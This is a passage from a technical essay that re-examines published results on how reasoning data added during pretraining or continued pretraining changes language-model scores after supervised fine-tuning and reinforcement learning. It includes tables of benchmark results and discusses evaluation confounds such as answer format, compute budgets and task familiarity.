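Akter and colleagues say the advantage of early reasoning data grows at every later stage of training. Their averages cover different tests at each stage, so individual tests give a better comparison across stages. Each cell in this table gives the baseline's score first and the mixed model's second. Both models had SFT on the high-quality set, then the same RL.

| Test | Before SFT | After SFT | After RL |
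|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 59.7 / 85.1 | 81.2 / 92.8 | 83.8 / 93.1 |
| MATH-500 | 34.6 / 59.6 | 69.9 / 90.9 | 72.1 / 87.1 |
| MMLU | 61.7 / 65.4 | 52.1 / 73.5 | 41.1 / 72.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.6 / 43.6 | 39.5 / 55.5 | 36.7 / 56.9 |
| AIME 2024 | – | 8.1 / 41.9 | 12.3 / 45.2 |
| AIME 2025 | – | 11.9 / 33.1 | 16.0 / 34.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | – | 15.9 / 32.2 | 28.2 / 31.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | – | 10.5 / 35.6 | 13.2 / 32.4 |

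In math, the mixed model's lead over the baseline shrank at each stage where the table allows a comparison with the untuned models. It fell from 25 points to 12 and then 9 on GSM8K, and from 25 to 21 and then 15 on MATH-500. Some of the shrinkage is unavoidable, because a model that already scores 85% has little room to improve. The ratio of errors on MATH-500 grew, however, with the baseline making 1.6 times as many errors as the mixed model before SFT and 3.3 times as many after it.

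The lead did grow on MMLU, a knowledge test, from 4 points to 21 and then 32, but largely because the baseline lost more than 20 points over the two stages. The baseline may have lost some knowledge, but I suspect it often failed to finish its reasoning or give a valid answer. Its GPQA-Diamond score after SFT, 15.9%, is well below the 25% expected from guessing, which supports this.

Averaged over the eight tests, the mixed model led by 20.8 points after SFT. The lead fell to 18.7 points after RL, which raised the baseline's average by 1.8 points and barely changed the mixed model's. The paper describes the AIME gain after RL as 39.3%, but its scores show a lead of 33 points for 2024 and 18 for 2025. Still, after identical SFT, the baseline scored 8% on AIME 2024 and the mixed model scored 42%, a gap far too large to come from a few lucky answers.

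### The same models with different fine-tuning data

In the paper's main comparison after SFT, the models with reasoning data have a smaller lead of 9.3 points, scoring 35.92 against the baseline's 26.62. Both scores are averages over SFT on three datasets (diverse, high-quality and mixed), and the 35.92 is also an average over the three models with reasoning data. After SFT on the high-quality set alone, these models average 44.99 and the baseline scores 29.92, a lead of 15.1 points.

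The baseline's scores with the other two datasets follow by subtraction, assuming that 26.62 is a plain average of the three.

| SFT data | Math, baseline | Math, with reasoning data | Code, baseline | Code, with reasoning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality set | 42.8 | 58.7 | 10.5 | 29.6 |
| Average of the other two sets | 30.3 | 31.6 | 5.4 | 10.3 |

The lead in math is 16 points with the high-quality set and about 1 point with the other two, so testing only those two would have led to the conclusion that 200 billion tokens of reasoning data did almost nothing.

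The length of the answers probably explains much of this. Most examples in the diverse and mixed sets have short answers, and SFT on them teaches a model to answer briefly, which works poorly on AIME problems. This hid the math ability that the model pretrained on the diverse set already had. When the team kept only the answers longer than 4,096 tokens, about 2% of that set, the model's math average rose from 28.4 to 61.0. Doubling the unfiltered data instead lowered it to 23.5.

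### Can more fine-tuning catch up?

Akter and colleagues gave the baseline twice as much SFT to see whether it could catch up with the three models that had reasoning data in pretraining. Its average rose to 34.0, still 3.3 points below the weakest of them, the high-quality model. The team concludes that SFT can't make up for weak pretraining.

The paper reports a 7.4-point gain from doubling, but it measures this from 26.62, the average over three datasets. All the other models in the table had SFT on the high-quality set only, so the right baseline is 29.92. The summary that Akter and colleagues published on NVIDIA's website gives the corrected gain of 4.1 points.

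About three quarters of the remaining gap in the overall average comes from LiveCodeBench, the only code test, where the baseline with doubled SFT scored 10 points below the high-quality model. Code has the same weight as math in that average. The baseline came within 2.5 points in math and slightly outscored the high-quality model in science, by 40.7 to 40.0.

If the two sides were meant to use equal compute, the test favored the baseline. Its additional SFT took extra training time, while the reasoning data replaced general text in pretraining and added none. This counts in favor of early reasoning data for a developer with a fixed budget.

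The baseline was trained on far less reasoning data than the high-quality model. SFT used 4.8 million samples. If these averaged 10,000 tokens, the baseline had 48 billion tokens of reasoning data, or 96 billion when its SFT was doubled. The high-quality model had about 200 billion from pretraining plus 48 billion from SFT.

As a very rough estimate, if every doubling of SFT added 4.1 points, an equal amount (248 billion tokens) would bring the baseline to about 40. That would be above the high-quality model's 37.3 but well below the diverse model's 46.7.

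Even this estimate holds only if there are new problems to train on. The high-quality set has only 1.2 million examples, so 4.8 million samples already require about four passes through it, and 248 billion tokens would require about 20. In EvoLM, math scores leveled off after about eight passes.

The results support a narrower claim than the paper's. Doubling the SFT wasn't enough, and the diverse set probably gave the model something that the extra SFT on the same examples couldn't. But the results don't show that the data had to come at the start. Testing that would require continuing to pretrain the finished baseline on the same 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, then applying the same SFT. Chen and colleagues ran a closer comparison with Llama 2 and found that continued pretraining on worked problems beat SFT on the same problems.

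### How fine-tuning changes a lead

The lead after SFT is the lead before it, plus the difference in what the two models gain from SFT:

$$D_{\text{after}} = D_{\text{before}} + g_R - g_0$$

Here $g_R$ is the gain from SFT for the model with reasoning data, and $g_0$ is the gain for the baseline. On MATH-500, Akter and colleagues' mixed model started 25.0 points ahead of the baseline. It gained 31.3 points from SFT while the baseline gained 35.3, so its lead fell to 21.0 points.

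SFT widens a model's lead over the baseline if the earlier training makes the SFT examples easier to learn from. It erases the lead if it teaches the baseline skills the other model already had. It can also hide a lead by training both models to answer in a way that suits the test badly, as the short answers did in math. An erased lead and a hidden one look the same after one round of SFT, but a second round on different data, starting from the same two models before SFT, can distinguish them.

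A lead from continued pretraining can grow on one test and shrink on another as SFT gets longer. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models on 100 billion tokens, mostly material from software projects, with some records of AI agents at work. They then gave this model and the original the same SFT, in a short version of 33 billion tokens and a full version of 100 billion.

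The tests were SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real bugs in Python projects, and a version with other programming languages.

| | Original, short SFT | Continued pretraining, short SFT | Original, full SFT | Continued pretraining, full SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 57.1 | 57.9 | 59.7 | 63.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 48.6 | 56.8 | 55.9 | 59.6 |

With longer SFT, the lead over the original model grew from 0.8 to 3.8 points on Python bugs but fell from 8.2 to 3.7 on other languages. The original model evidently learned a lot about other languages from the extra SFT.

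In a longer run from a later checkpoint, the model given 500 billion tokens of continued pretraining led the original model by 3.8 and 7.0 points after both had full SFT. The original model received no other text in place of those tokens, so some of the gains could come from extra training. But its SFT included 100 billion tokens of closely related data, which makes the gains harder to explain by answer format.

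In *MIRA*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a model already specialized in programming, on about 50 billion tokens of code-related data. They then applied supervised fine-tuning to every model, using the same 400,000 examples. They report that the model with continued pretraining had no lead on one kind of task and very large leads on others.

| Task | Original model | Original with SFT | Continued pretraining and SFT |
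|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | 46.9 | 53.9 | 53.7 |
| Programming in eight languages | 59.1 | 72.6 | 67.4 |
| Database queries | 6.3 | 64.2 | 94.2 |
| Software engineering | 0.3 | 3.7 | 40.0 |

The software-engineering score for SFT alone can be calculated from the published overall average. Continued pretraining made no difference on short programs and lowered the score across eight programming languages by 5 points. The team doesn't report scores for the continually pretrained model before SFT, so it's unclear whether it had a lead on short programs that SFT erased.

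The score for database queries rose by 88 points from the original model to the final one. SFT alone accounts for 58 of those points, and the other 30 are the difference between two fine-tuned models. On BIRD, the harder of the two database tests, the score rose from 48.5% to 90.3%, which suggests that the new data contained questions much like those in the test.

### Measuring how fast a model learns

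One fine-tuned score may also give a misleading ranking if the models learn at different speeds. *No Second Run* (2026) therefore fine-tunes each base model on the same data and tests it at several points along the way. It describes the results by a starting score and a slope, which amounts to a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$s_m(N) \approx b_m + k_m \log_{10}(N/N_0)$$

$s_m(N)$ is the score of model $m$ after $N$ units of SFT data, $b_m$ is its score at the first test, after $N_0$ units, and $k_m$ is the gain for every tenfold increase in data.

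Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model starts at 40 and gains 5 points per tenfold increase in SFT data, while another starts at 36 and gains 9. The two are level after ten times as much data, and the second is 4 points ahead after a hundred times. *No Second Run* found a real reversal of this kind, in which a model that started out weaker overtook a stronger one after enough SFT. A comparison of continued-pretraining mixes should therefore use about as much SFT as the finished model will get.

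### Choosing a mix by fine-tuning every candidate

Some developers now choose their data by comparing models after identical supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Ettinger and colleagues retested their full-size Olmo 3 runs after SFT and report results for three of their five successive candidate data mixes.

| Candidate mix | Average before SFT | Average after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 49.7 | 35.2 |
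| Round 3 | 50.7 | 35.3 |
| Round 5 | 53.1 | 37.3 |

The tests differ before and after SFT, so only the changes between rounds are informative. From round 1 to round 3, the mix improved by 1.0 point before SFT but only 0.1 after it, so this improvement would have looked worthwhile from the base scores alone. From round 3 to round 5, it improved by 2.4 points before SFT and 2.0 after it, even though the team had removed test questions from the data between those rounds.

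A model's score before SFT can be badly misleading. The team removed chat markers from the instruction data, and with the markers left in, the GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to 0, mainly because the grading program couldn't parse the answers. SFT teaches a model to use these markers properly, so the two versions might well have scored about the same after it.

Ettinger and colleagues also tested a mix without the reasoning traces and instruction data, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including that data raised the math average from 43.1 to 48.7 before SFT. Gains of this sort are the most likely to shrink after SFT, since SFT uses the same kind of data, but the team reports no post-SFT scores for the mix without the traces and instruction data.

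*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes the training of DeepSeek-V4 models for operations research, which covers problems such as scheduling and routing. The developers use a checkpoint only after comparing continued pretraining followed by SFT with SFT alone, using the same SFT data, settings and number of steps for both. They prefer a checkpoint that does better on the main tests and keeps its general abilities.

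Fine-tuning every candidate takes a lot of compute, so developers want a lighter test of the base model that predicts the result. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) provides some evidence that this is possible. Three base models that received the same 16.8 billion tokens of SFT scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The models ranked in the same order on tests that took little compute and were run before fine-tuning, including one of how well each model predicted the decisive steps in solving a task.

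Singhal and colleagues tried similar tests and found them too unreliable for choosing between recipes. The two findings are compatible because the three base models were at least 8 points apart, whereas candidate mixes for a single model often differ by only a few points. A test that can rank very different models may not detect such small differences.

Shorter SFT is another way to save money, and Singhal and colleagues use their 33-billion-token version as a quick check, but it too can miss differences that appear after full SFT. On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained on the full mix led the original by 0.8 points after short SFT and by 3.8 after full SFT. A model trained on a mix without the records of agents at work scored 1.0 point below the original after short SFT and 0.8 above it after full SFT. The differences of 1.0 point or less are within the variation between their runs.

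## Comparisons after reinforcement learning

SFT trains a model on target answers, but in RL the model learns only from answers it generates. RL can therefore turn a barely visible difference in two base models' scores into a large one. The studies in this section mostly use comparison (6), in which both models go through identical RL before testing.

### At least one correct answer in 16 tries

Most of these studies use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that scores each answer against its group's average, as in Olmo 3's RL. The model learns nothing from a group that is all correct or all wrong, and all-wrong groups probably held back the untouched base models of Runwal and colleagues. When the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 tries is

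$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

| Chance of success on one try | At least one success in 16 tries | At least one success in 96 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 9% |
| 1% | 15% | 62% |
| 5% | 56% | 99% |
| 20% | 97% | almost 100% |

Suppose one model succeeds on 0.1% of its attempts at some hard problems and another succeeds on 1%. Their base scores differ by less than a point, but the second model gets a group of attempts it can learn from about nine times as often. The last column applies to a run that returns to each problem six times, assuming the chance of success stays the same. In practice, that chance rises as the model learns from other problems.

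RL does little for a model on problems it has already mastered, so a weaker model can catch up on those problems. RL would probably narrow the stronger model's lead on easy tests, as it did on GSM8K in NVIDIA's models, and widen it on hard ones.

Pass@k is therefore a better predictor of performance after RL than pass@1 is. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, models with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it.

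RL often makes a model more reliable without letting it solve more problems. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports that RL raised the pass@1 of the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B from 23.4% to 31.1% on AMC 2023, a high-school contest. With the largest number of attempts, however, the model solved every problem before RL and only 87.5% of them afterwards.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that RL can do more. The study trained small models on chess games and then ran RL on chess puzzles. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. This fits the calculation, since a move with a probability of 5% appears in more than half of all groups of 16. RL also made wrong moves more likely on hard puzzles.

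### Making Llama respond to RL

Researchers had found that RL worked well on Qwen models and poorly on Llama models. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, asked whether continued pretraining could make RL work better on Llama. They first ran the same RL on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, using about 8,000 math problems, 16 tries per question and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. Qwen's answers grew steadily longer and its scores rose. Llama learned to start with an answer box and then repeat itself until it reached the limit. Its scores hardly improved, and its GSM8K score fell.

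The team then continued pretraining Llama on several data mixes, using 20 billion tokens of each, and repeated the RL on each resulting model. They plot the scores after RL as curves but don't tabulate them, so the summary below has no exact figures.

| Training data | Base-model tests | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| FineMath-4plus web pages | Better than untouched Llama | Only slightly better than untouched Llama |
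| MegaMath-Web-Pro web pages | Slightly better than FineMath-4plus | Much better than untouched Llama |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro with 10% short worked solutions | Marginally better than the pages alone | No better than the pages alone |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro with 10% long worked solutions | Marginally better than the pages alone | Much better than the pages alone, but unstable |

In the first two rows, a small difference becomes a large one. The team attributes this to data quality, but a language model had also rewritten the MegaMath pages into denser, better organized text, so the model trained on them may have learned to answer more clearly as well as to do better math. The model trained on FineMath-4plus failed much as Llama had without continued pretraining, writing an answer box followed by the word "Solution" over and over. Repeated data is an unlikely cause, because training on 20 billion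 tokens meant about two passes over FineMath-4plus and one and a half over MegaMath-Web-Pro.

FineMath did help in EvoLM, where Qi and colleagues applied SFT before RL. A corpus that does badly when RL starts directly from the base model may still do well if SFT first teaches the model how to answer.

### Long solutions and unstable training

The long worked solutions came from OpenR1-Math-220K, a set of reasoning traces that can include self-checking and backtracking. Models trained on them could write up to 8,192 tokens per answer during RL, twice the limit for the others, so the higher limit may explain some of their advantage. Their answers also tended to grow abruptly longer, and their scores then dropped.

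Wang and colleagues replaced 1% of the mix, about 200 million tokens, with general instructions and conversations. With short solutions, this produced an advantage after about 200 steps of RL and made answer length grow more smoothly. With long solutions, it improved scores after about 150 steps but didn't prevent the later decline.

A more detailed prompt that asked the model to think before answering also made length grow more smoothly, but scores still fell late in training. Raising the length limit in stages worked. The limit was 2,048 tokens for the first 200 steps, 4,096 until step 320 and 8,192 until step 400. The same long-solution data could therefore look like a good or bad choice depending on the RL settings.

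### Gains that appeared only after RL

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama on 100 billion tokens of a larger MegaMath collection and ran RL from the checkpoints at 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens. On base-model tests, the 70- and 100-billion-token checkpoints scored about the same, and both were well ahead of the 20-billion-token one. After RL, the 100-billion-token model was ahead of the 70-billion-token one, so the last 30 billion tokens had a benefit that was not visible in the base-model scores.

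However, all three checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, and only the last had completed the schedule. The advantage after RL may partly come from the lower learning rate.

Shen and colleagues avoided this problem in a math experiment. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from math web pages. They saved 14 copies of the model during this run, the first at 10 billion tokens, and trained each on 5 billion more while lowering the learning rate. All 14 then received the same SFT and RL. The team described each model's progress in RL with a line, as *No Second Run* did for SFT, giving its score at a fixed amount of compute and its gain for every tenfold increase in compute. Both numbers were higher for models that had trained on more tokens before SFT and RL. The experiment started from scratch and didn't include a model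 trained on more general text instead, so it can't separate the effect of math text from that of more training of any kind.

### The 200-billion-token recipe

For their final models, Wang and colleagues trained Llama on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. About 73% came from the larger MegaMath collection, 10% was general web text, and most of the rest was math-related code and short worked solutions. They then trained three versions of this model on another 20 billion tokens each, with a falling learning rate. The data for each version was 55% math web pages, 5% general web text, 10% instructions and 30% worked solutions. The solutions were long for one version, short for another, and a combination of both for the third.

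The team chose the 30% share after trying 10% to 40% in runs of 10 billion tokens, each followed by RL. Raising the share of solutions helped up to about 30%. Solutions derived from sources such as the GSM8K and MATH training problems helped more than solutions from web documents.

The table gives the base scores for the 3B model before RL. The average also includes OlympiadBench and AMC 2023.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of four tests |
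|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched Llama 3.2 3B | 30.5 | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| After 200 billion tokens | 56.0 | 22.4 | 21.7 |
| With 20 billion more, long solutions | 56.1 | 25.8 | 23.5 |
| With 20 billion more, short solutions | 63.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |
| With 20 billion more, both | 64.4 | 30.8 | 27.3 |

Of the three versions of the 3B model, the one with long solutions had the lowest average before RL but the best results after it, roughly level with Qwen2.5 3B. The other two finished slightly behind, mainly on the harder tests. Choosing a version by its score before RL would therefore have missed the best one. For the 1B model, the version with long solutions started more than 5 points behind the one with short solutions and was still slightly behind after RL.

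Llama clearly became much easier to improve with RL. It is less clear how much of this required math text, because no comparison model was trained on 220 billion tokens of general text. Some of the improvement also probably came from worked solutions that resembled the problems used in RL and testing.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Continued pretraining uses compute that a developer could spend on more RL instead. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) compares these two uses of compute using program-generated problems, which gave the researchers control over everything the models had trained on.

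Each problem is a chain of arithmetic operations described in words. For example, a zoo might have 3 lions, twice as many bears as lions, and 4 more owls than bears. Finding the number of owls takes two operations and gives 10. The researchers trained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The models could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost never those with 15 to 20. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

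The first experiments tested RL without continued pretraining. On problems within the original range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20, so the models learned to solve problems longer than any in their training. When the RL problems were too easy or too hard, the rewards barely rose.

A second experiment used a setting that was rare in pretraining, such as a school instead of a zoo. When 0.1% or less of the pretraining data used this setting, RL did not transfer the skill to it. With 1%, RL succeeded even on long problems, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two operations each. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) makes the related argument that developers should choose continued-pretraining data to teach the skills RL will need, rather than to get the highest score before RL.

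For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues had to express RL and continued pretraining in the same unit. Training a model with $P$ weights on one token takes about $6P$ calculations. In RL, each token takes about $2P$ to generate, $2P$ to check against a fixed reference model and $6P$ to train on, or $10P$ in total. The RL cost in equivalent training tokens is therefore

$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \frac{10P}{6P}\,N r L = \frac{5}{3}\,N r L$$

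where $N$ is the number of questions, $r$ is the number of attempts per question (6 here) and $L$ is the length of a question and answer (2,048 tokens). Each question then costs as much as 20,480 tokens of ordinary training. A run of 100 steps with 1,024 questions each costs about 2.1 billion tokens.

The study compared RL alone, continued pretraining alone, and three mixtures that used 20%, 50% or 80% of the training budget for RL. Both kinds of training used mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, continued pretraining followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8%. The mixture with 80% RL did best on these longer problems, while the one with 20% RL had the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations.

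The main text pairs 100 steps of RL with 1 billion tokens of continued pretraining, although the budget formula gives 2.1 billion. The appendix pairs them correctly, so this may be a slip. The formula also counts every attempt as maximum length. Real attempts were probably shorter, in which case RL alone used less compute than its budget allowed.

The advantage also depends on the token budget. At 8.4 billion tokens and above, RL alone had the best pass@128 on the hardest problems, though the mixture with 80% RL still had the best pass@1. The original pretraining used only slightly more than 8.4 billion tokens. With enough attempts, RL can apparently find the rare successes that continued pretraining would have made more common.

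### Inside and outside the training tasks

A model without continued pretraining can also nearly catch up on the tasks used in RL but remain behind on others. *MidTool* (2026) studies models that learn to use software tools. Those with continued pretraining earned higher rewards early in RL, and those without it later came close. But on three other tool-use benchmarks, the models with continued pretraining kept a clear lead.

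On programming, Singhal and colleagues gave their two Nemotron models the same 20 steps of RL after full SFT. The model with continued pretraining started about 2 points ahead on SWE-bench Verified and stayed ahead throughout. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer terminal, its pass@8 held steady, while that of the model without continued pretraining fell from 46.1% to 39.3%, a difference of only six tasks out of 89. The team notes that 20 steps are too few to tell whether continued pretraining increases how much RL can improve a model.

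### Thoughts in web pages, then RL

In their Llama 3 8B experiment, Tan and colleagues also tried the extra stage of RL in which the model thinks before predicting the next part of a page. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each prediction with the real text and gave a reward of 1 or 0. They call the whole procedure "thinking mid-training". The table gives averages over GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench, AMC 2023 and GPQA-Diamond, before and after the same final RL on math problems.

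| Continued pretraining | Before final RL | After final RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| Pages alone | 10.0 | 16.5 |
| Pages with thoughts | 22.2 | 34.8 |
| Pages with thoughts, then RL on pages | 33.9 | 38.4 |

After the final RL, the lead from adding thoughts to the pages grew from 12 points to 18, while the lead from the extra stage of RL on pages shrank from 12 points to less than 4. The final RL evidently taught much of what the extra stage had, such as reasoning at length and finishing with an answer, but it didn't make up for leaving thoughts out of the pages.

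The team describes the full procedure as a 3.2-fold improvement over RL alone, from 12.0 to 38.4. Its 2.3-fold improvement over pages alone is a more useful comparison, because the untouched model's low scores partly reflect how the team prompted it.

### A stronger baseline for next-chunk reasoning

This extra stage uses next-chunk reasoning RL, which rewards a model for predicting the next part of a text. Several teams had reported that it worked better than SFT on the same text. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the SFT baselines in those comparisons used only ordinary text. Training on short solutions alone can make a model less likely to reason at length, which RL depends on.

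They therefore added a baseline that mixed short solutions with long reasoning traces in a single stage of SFT. All the models started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The data came from the Art of Problem Solving website and included 421,000 short solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 152,000 long solutions, all with correct final answers. After the first stage of training, every model went through the same RL on about 17,000 math problems. The table gives averages over six sets of contest problems.

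| First stage | Before math RL | After math RL |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on long solutions only | 48.9 | 59.0 |
| SFT on short solutions, then on long ones | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| SFT on both mixed together | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| SFT on long solutions, then next-token RL on short ones | 50.8 | 64.2 |
| SFT on long solutions, then next-sentence RL on short ones | 51.2 | 63.6 |

The mixed model ranked last before reinforcement learning and first after it. Next-chunk RL still beat SFT on long solutions alone, as earlier work would suggest, but it scored 3 to 4 points below the mixed model and took more than 60 times as much computing time on the same short solutions. On AIME 2026, however, the next-sentence version scored 72.2% and the mixed model 70.4%. A 3-point lead might not hold with other training seeds, but even a tie would favor the mixed model because it takes so much less compute.

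Next-chunk RL could have been at a disadvantage because it covered fewer of the short solutions in its training time. To check this, Tang and colleagues ran it on the mixed model, which had already trained on all of those solutions. Scores after math RL stayed the same or fell slightly. The method also often rewarded easy predictions. It was supposed to concentrate on tokens that require reasoning, but the model could already predict nearly half of them correctly without reasoning.

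The mixed model's low starting score seems to have been a formatting problem. The model sometimes skipped its reasoning or gave the answer in an inconsistent form, because the two kinds of solution looked so different. During RL, its answers quickly became consistent, and its accuracy rose at the same time.

Training on short and long solutions in sequence gave better scores before RL than training on a mix of them, but worse scores after it, probably because the second stage erased part of what the model learned in the first. On 100 of the short-solution problems, the mixed model scored 68.6% after RL and the sequential model 59.2%. The comparison covered only one ratio of short to long solutions, and only math.

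### Why Qwen got worse

This reversal matters for a puzzling result from Tan and colleagues, in which continued pretraining lowered the math scores of Qwen3-8B-Base. Its average on the same five tests used for Llama fell from 59.0 to 47.4 after training on pages alone and to 42.9 with thoughts added. RL on pages brought it back to 59.5. These averages were calculated from the individual scores because the published averages don't match them.

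Qwen's earlier training is the obvious explanation. Tan and colleagues chose Llama 3 for their main experiment because it had not been through a mid-training stage. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Llama models also gained more than Qwen2.5 models from training on 100 billion tokens of pages with added reasoning, followed by SFT. Llama 3.2 3B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 5.8% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that Llama's original data contained less reasoning.

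But the Qwen2.5 models in that study still improved. Earlier exposure can explain why a model gains little from more reasoning data, but it can't by itself explain a loss of 12 points after training on web pages, or 16 after training on pages with thoughts. The training must also have disrupted something Qwen could already do.

The quick recovery suggests that much of the loss was in the ability to produce a usable answer. RL on pages took 1,000 steps and about 200 million tokens, which is very little for relearning lost mathematics. Some forgetting is also possible, since the GSM8K score ended at 89.1%, slightly below its original 90.7%, but GPQA-Diamond rose from 38.8% to 42.5%.

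Tan and colleagues report Qwen scores only from before the final RL on math problems, when Tang and colleagues' best model looked worst. Giving the original Qwen model and the three trained versions the same math RL would show whether the supervised training did lasting harm.

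## Task familiarity and contaminated tests

Some of the reasoning-focused data in the Olmo 3 and IBM mixes, and in many others, looks much like the tests. A higher score after such training may reflect practice with a type of question, or memory of particular questions, more than new ability. Researchers check for practice by giving every model the same amount of it before the test. To check for memory, they search the training data for leaked test questions or test the models on newly written ones.

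### Equal practice before the test

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding instruction data to pretraining or choosing a data mix by its benchmark scores. They consider this legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves, but it makes scores hard to compare. To correct for it, they propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it, a method now called train-before-test.

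They tried this on 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted each model's accuracy $A$ to

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $C$ is the compute used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point on the log scale where scores start to rise above guessing, and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023, around when developers began to report putting instruction data into pretraining, and 0 for older ones. The number of interest is $\theta$, the newer models' lead at equal compute.

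The lead was 19 points on GSM8K and 7 on MMLU. The team then fine-tuned every model for three passes, on about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K and about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU. The lead shrank to about half a point on both tests, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Using only older models, the team also created such a lead on purpose by fine-tuning them, which put them 22 points ahead of their untouched copies on GSM8K. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed the gap.

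Leaked questions probably explain little of newer models' lead on multiple-choice tests. On ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, newer models had no real advantage when each model's answer was taken to be the answer text it assigned the highest probability. When the same questions came with lettered options, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. A model that had memorized the answers should have done well in both formats.

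The math result is harder to interpret because fine-tuning on 200 million tokens of worked problems teaches more than how to lay out an answer. The older models may have caught up partly by learning math. For this reason, Chen and colleagues used only 1% of their problems in their format check. Either way, a short round of fine-tuning was enough for the older models to catch up with the newer ones.

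In a follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether benchmarks rank models more similarly after the models get equal practice. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning. For the two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so they ranked about 92% of pairs in the same order instead of 78%.

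This is good evidence that unequal practice distorts rankings, but weaker evidence that the method can judge a continued-pretraining mix. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so much of the agreement must reflect size. Models trained from the same base on two different data mixes would score much closer together. The 24 benchmarks also include no code test.

### One worked example and a majority vote

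Train-before-test needs suitable practice data. Wang and Heckel found that with SFT, the choice of data can change a model's score by more than 16 points, so they replaced SFT with RL on the test's own questions, in two steps.

In the first step, the model trains repeatedly on a single problem whose answer is known, writing 32 solutions each time and earning a reward for each correct one. This teaches it what a usable answer looks like. In the second step, the model works through the test questions without their answers. It again writes 32 solutions to each, and the program treats the most common final answer as correct. If 14 attempts at the baker's problem end in 46 and no other answer is as common, those 14 earn the reward. If the most common answer is instead 42, which is wrong, the training reinforces the mistake. The vote therefore helps a model mainly on questions where its most common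 answer is already right.

The vote can also fail completely, because a unanimous answer always wins even when it is wrong. On a medical diagnosis test, a model that skipped the first step learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses.

Wang and Heckel applied both steps to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to variants that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. The variants' published scores were on average 27.07 points higher than the base model's. After the two steps, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the variants. They conclude that many reported gains from fine-tuning came from familiarity with the task, not better reasoning.

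Training on the test questions, even without answers, could overfit the model to them. To check, the team trained smaller models on 250 of the MATH500 questions and found that accuracy was almost the same on those as on the other 250. The choice of the single worked example made a difference of less than one point, so the method is much more stable than SFT.

The split-half check rules out memorizing individual questions. It can't show that the training taught no math, because both halves contain the same kinds of problem. Several of the variants had been through RL on math problems, so the two steps gave the base model some similar training. The safest reading is that a few hundred steps of RL could also add most of what these recipes added.

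Some of the narrowing also comes from a change in test conditions. The scores before training are from the original papers, while the team measured those after training itself, with answers limited to 3,072 tokens. A pair of Llama models shows the effect on MATH500.

| Model | Published score | After the two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained further on math questions and answers | 0.6 | 40.5 |
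| The same model after RL | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Gap | 49.4 | 5.8 |

The gap narrowed by 44 points, about 40 of them because the base model's score rose. The other 4 came from a drop in the fine-tuned model's score, which may be due more to the token limit or the prompt than to familiarity with the task.

One kind of model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead of the base model after both had been through the two steps. These models had trained on reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Their real advantage may be larger than measured, because a limit of 3,072 tokens is tight for models that reason at length.

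### Base models that had already studied math

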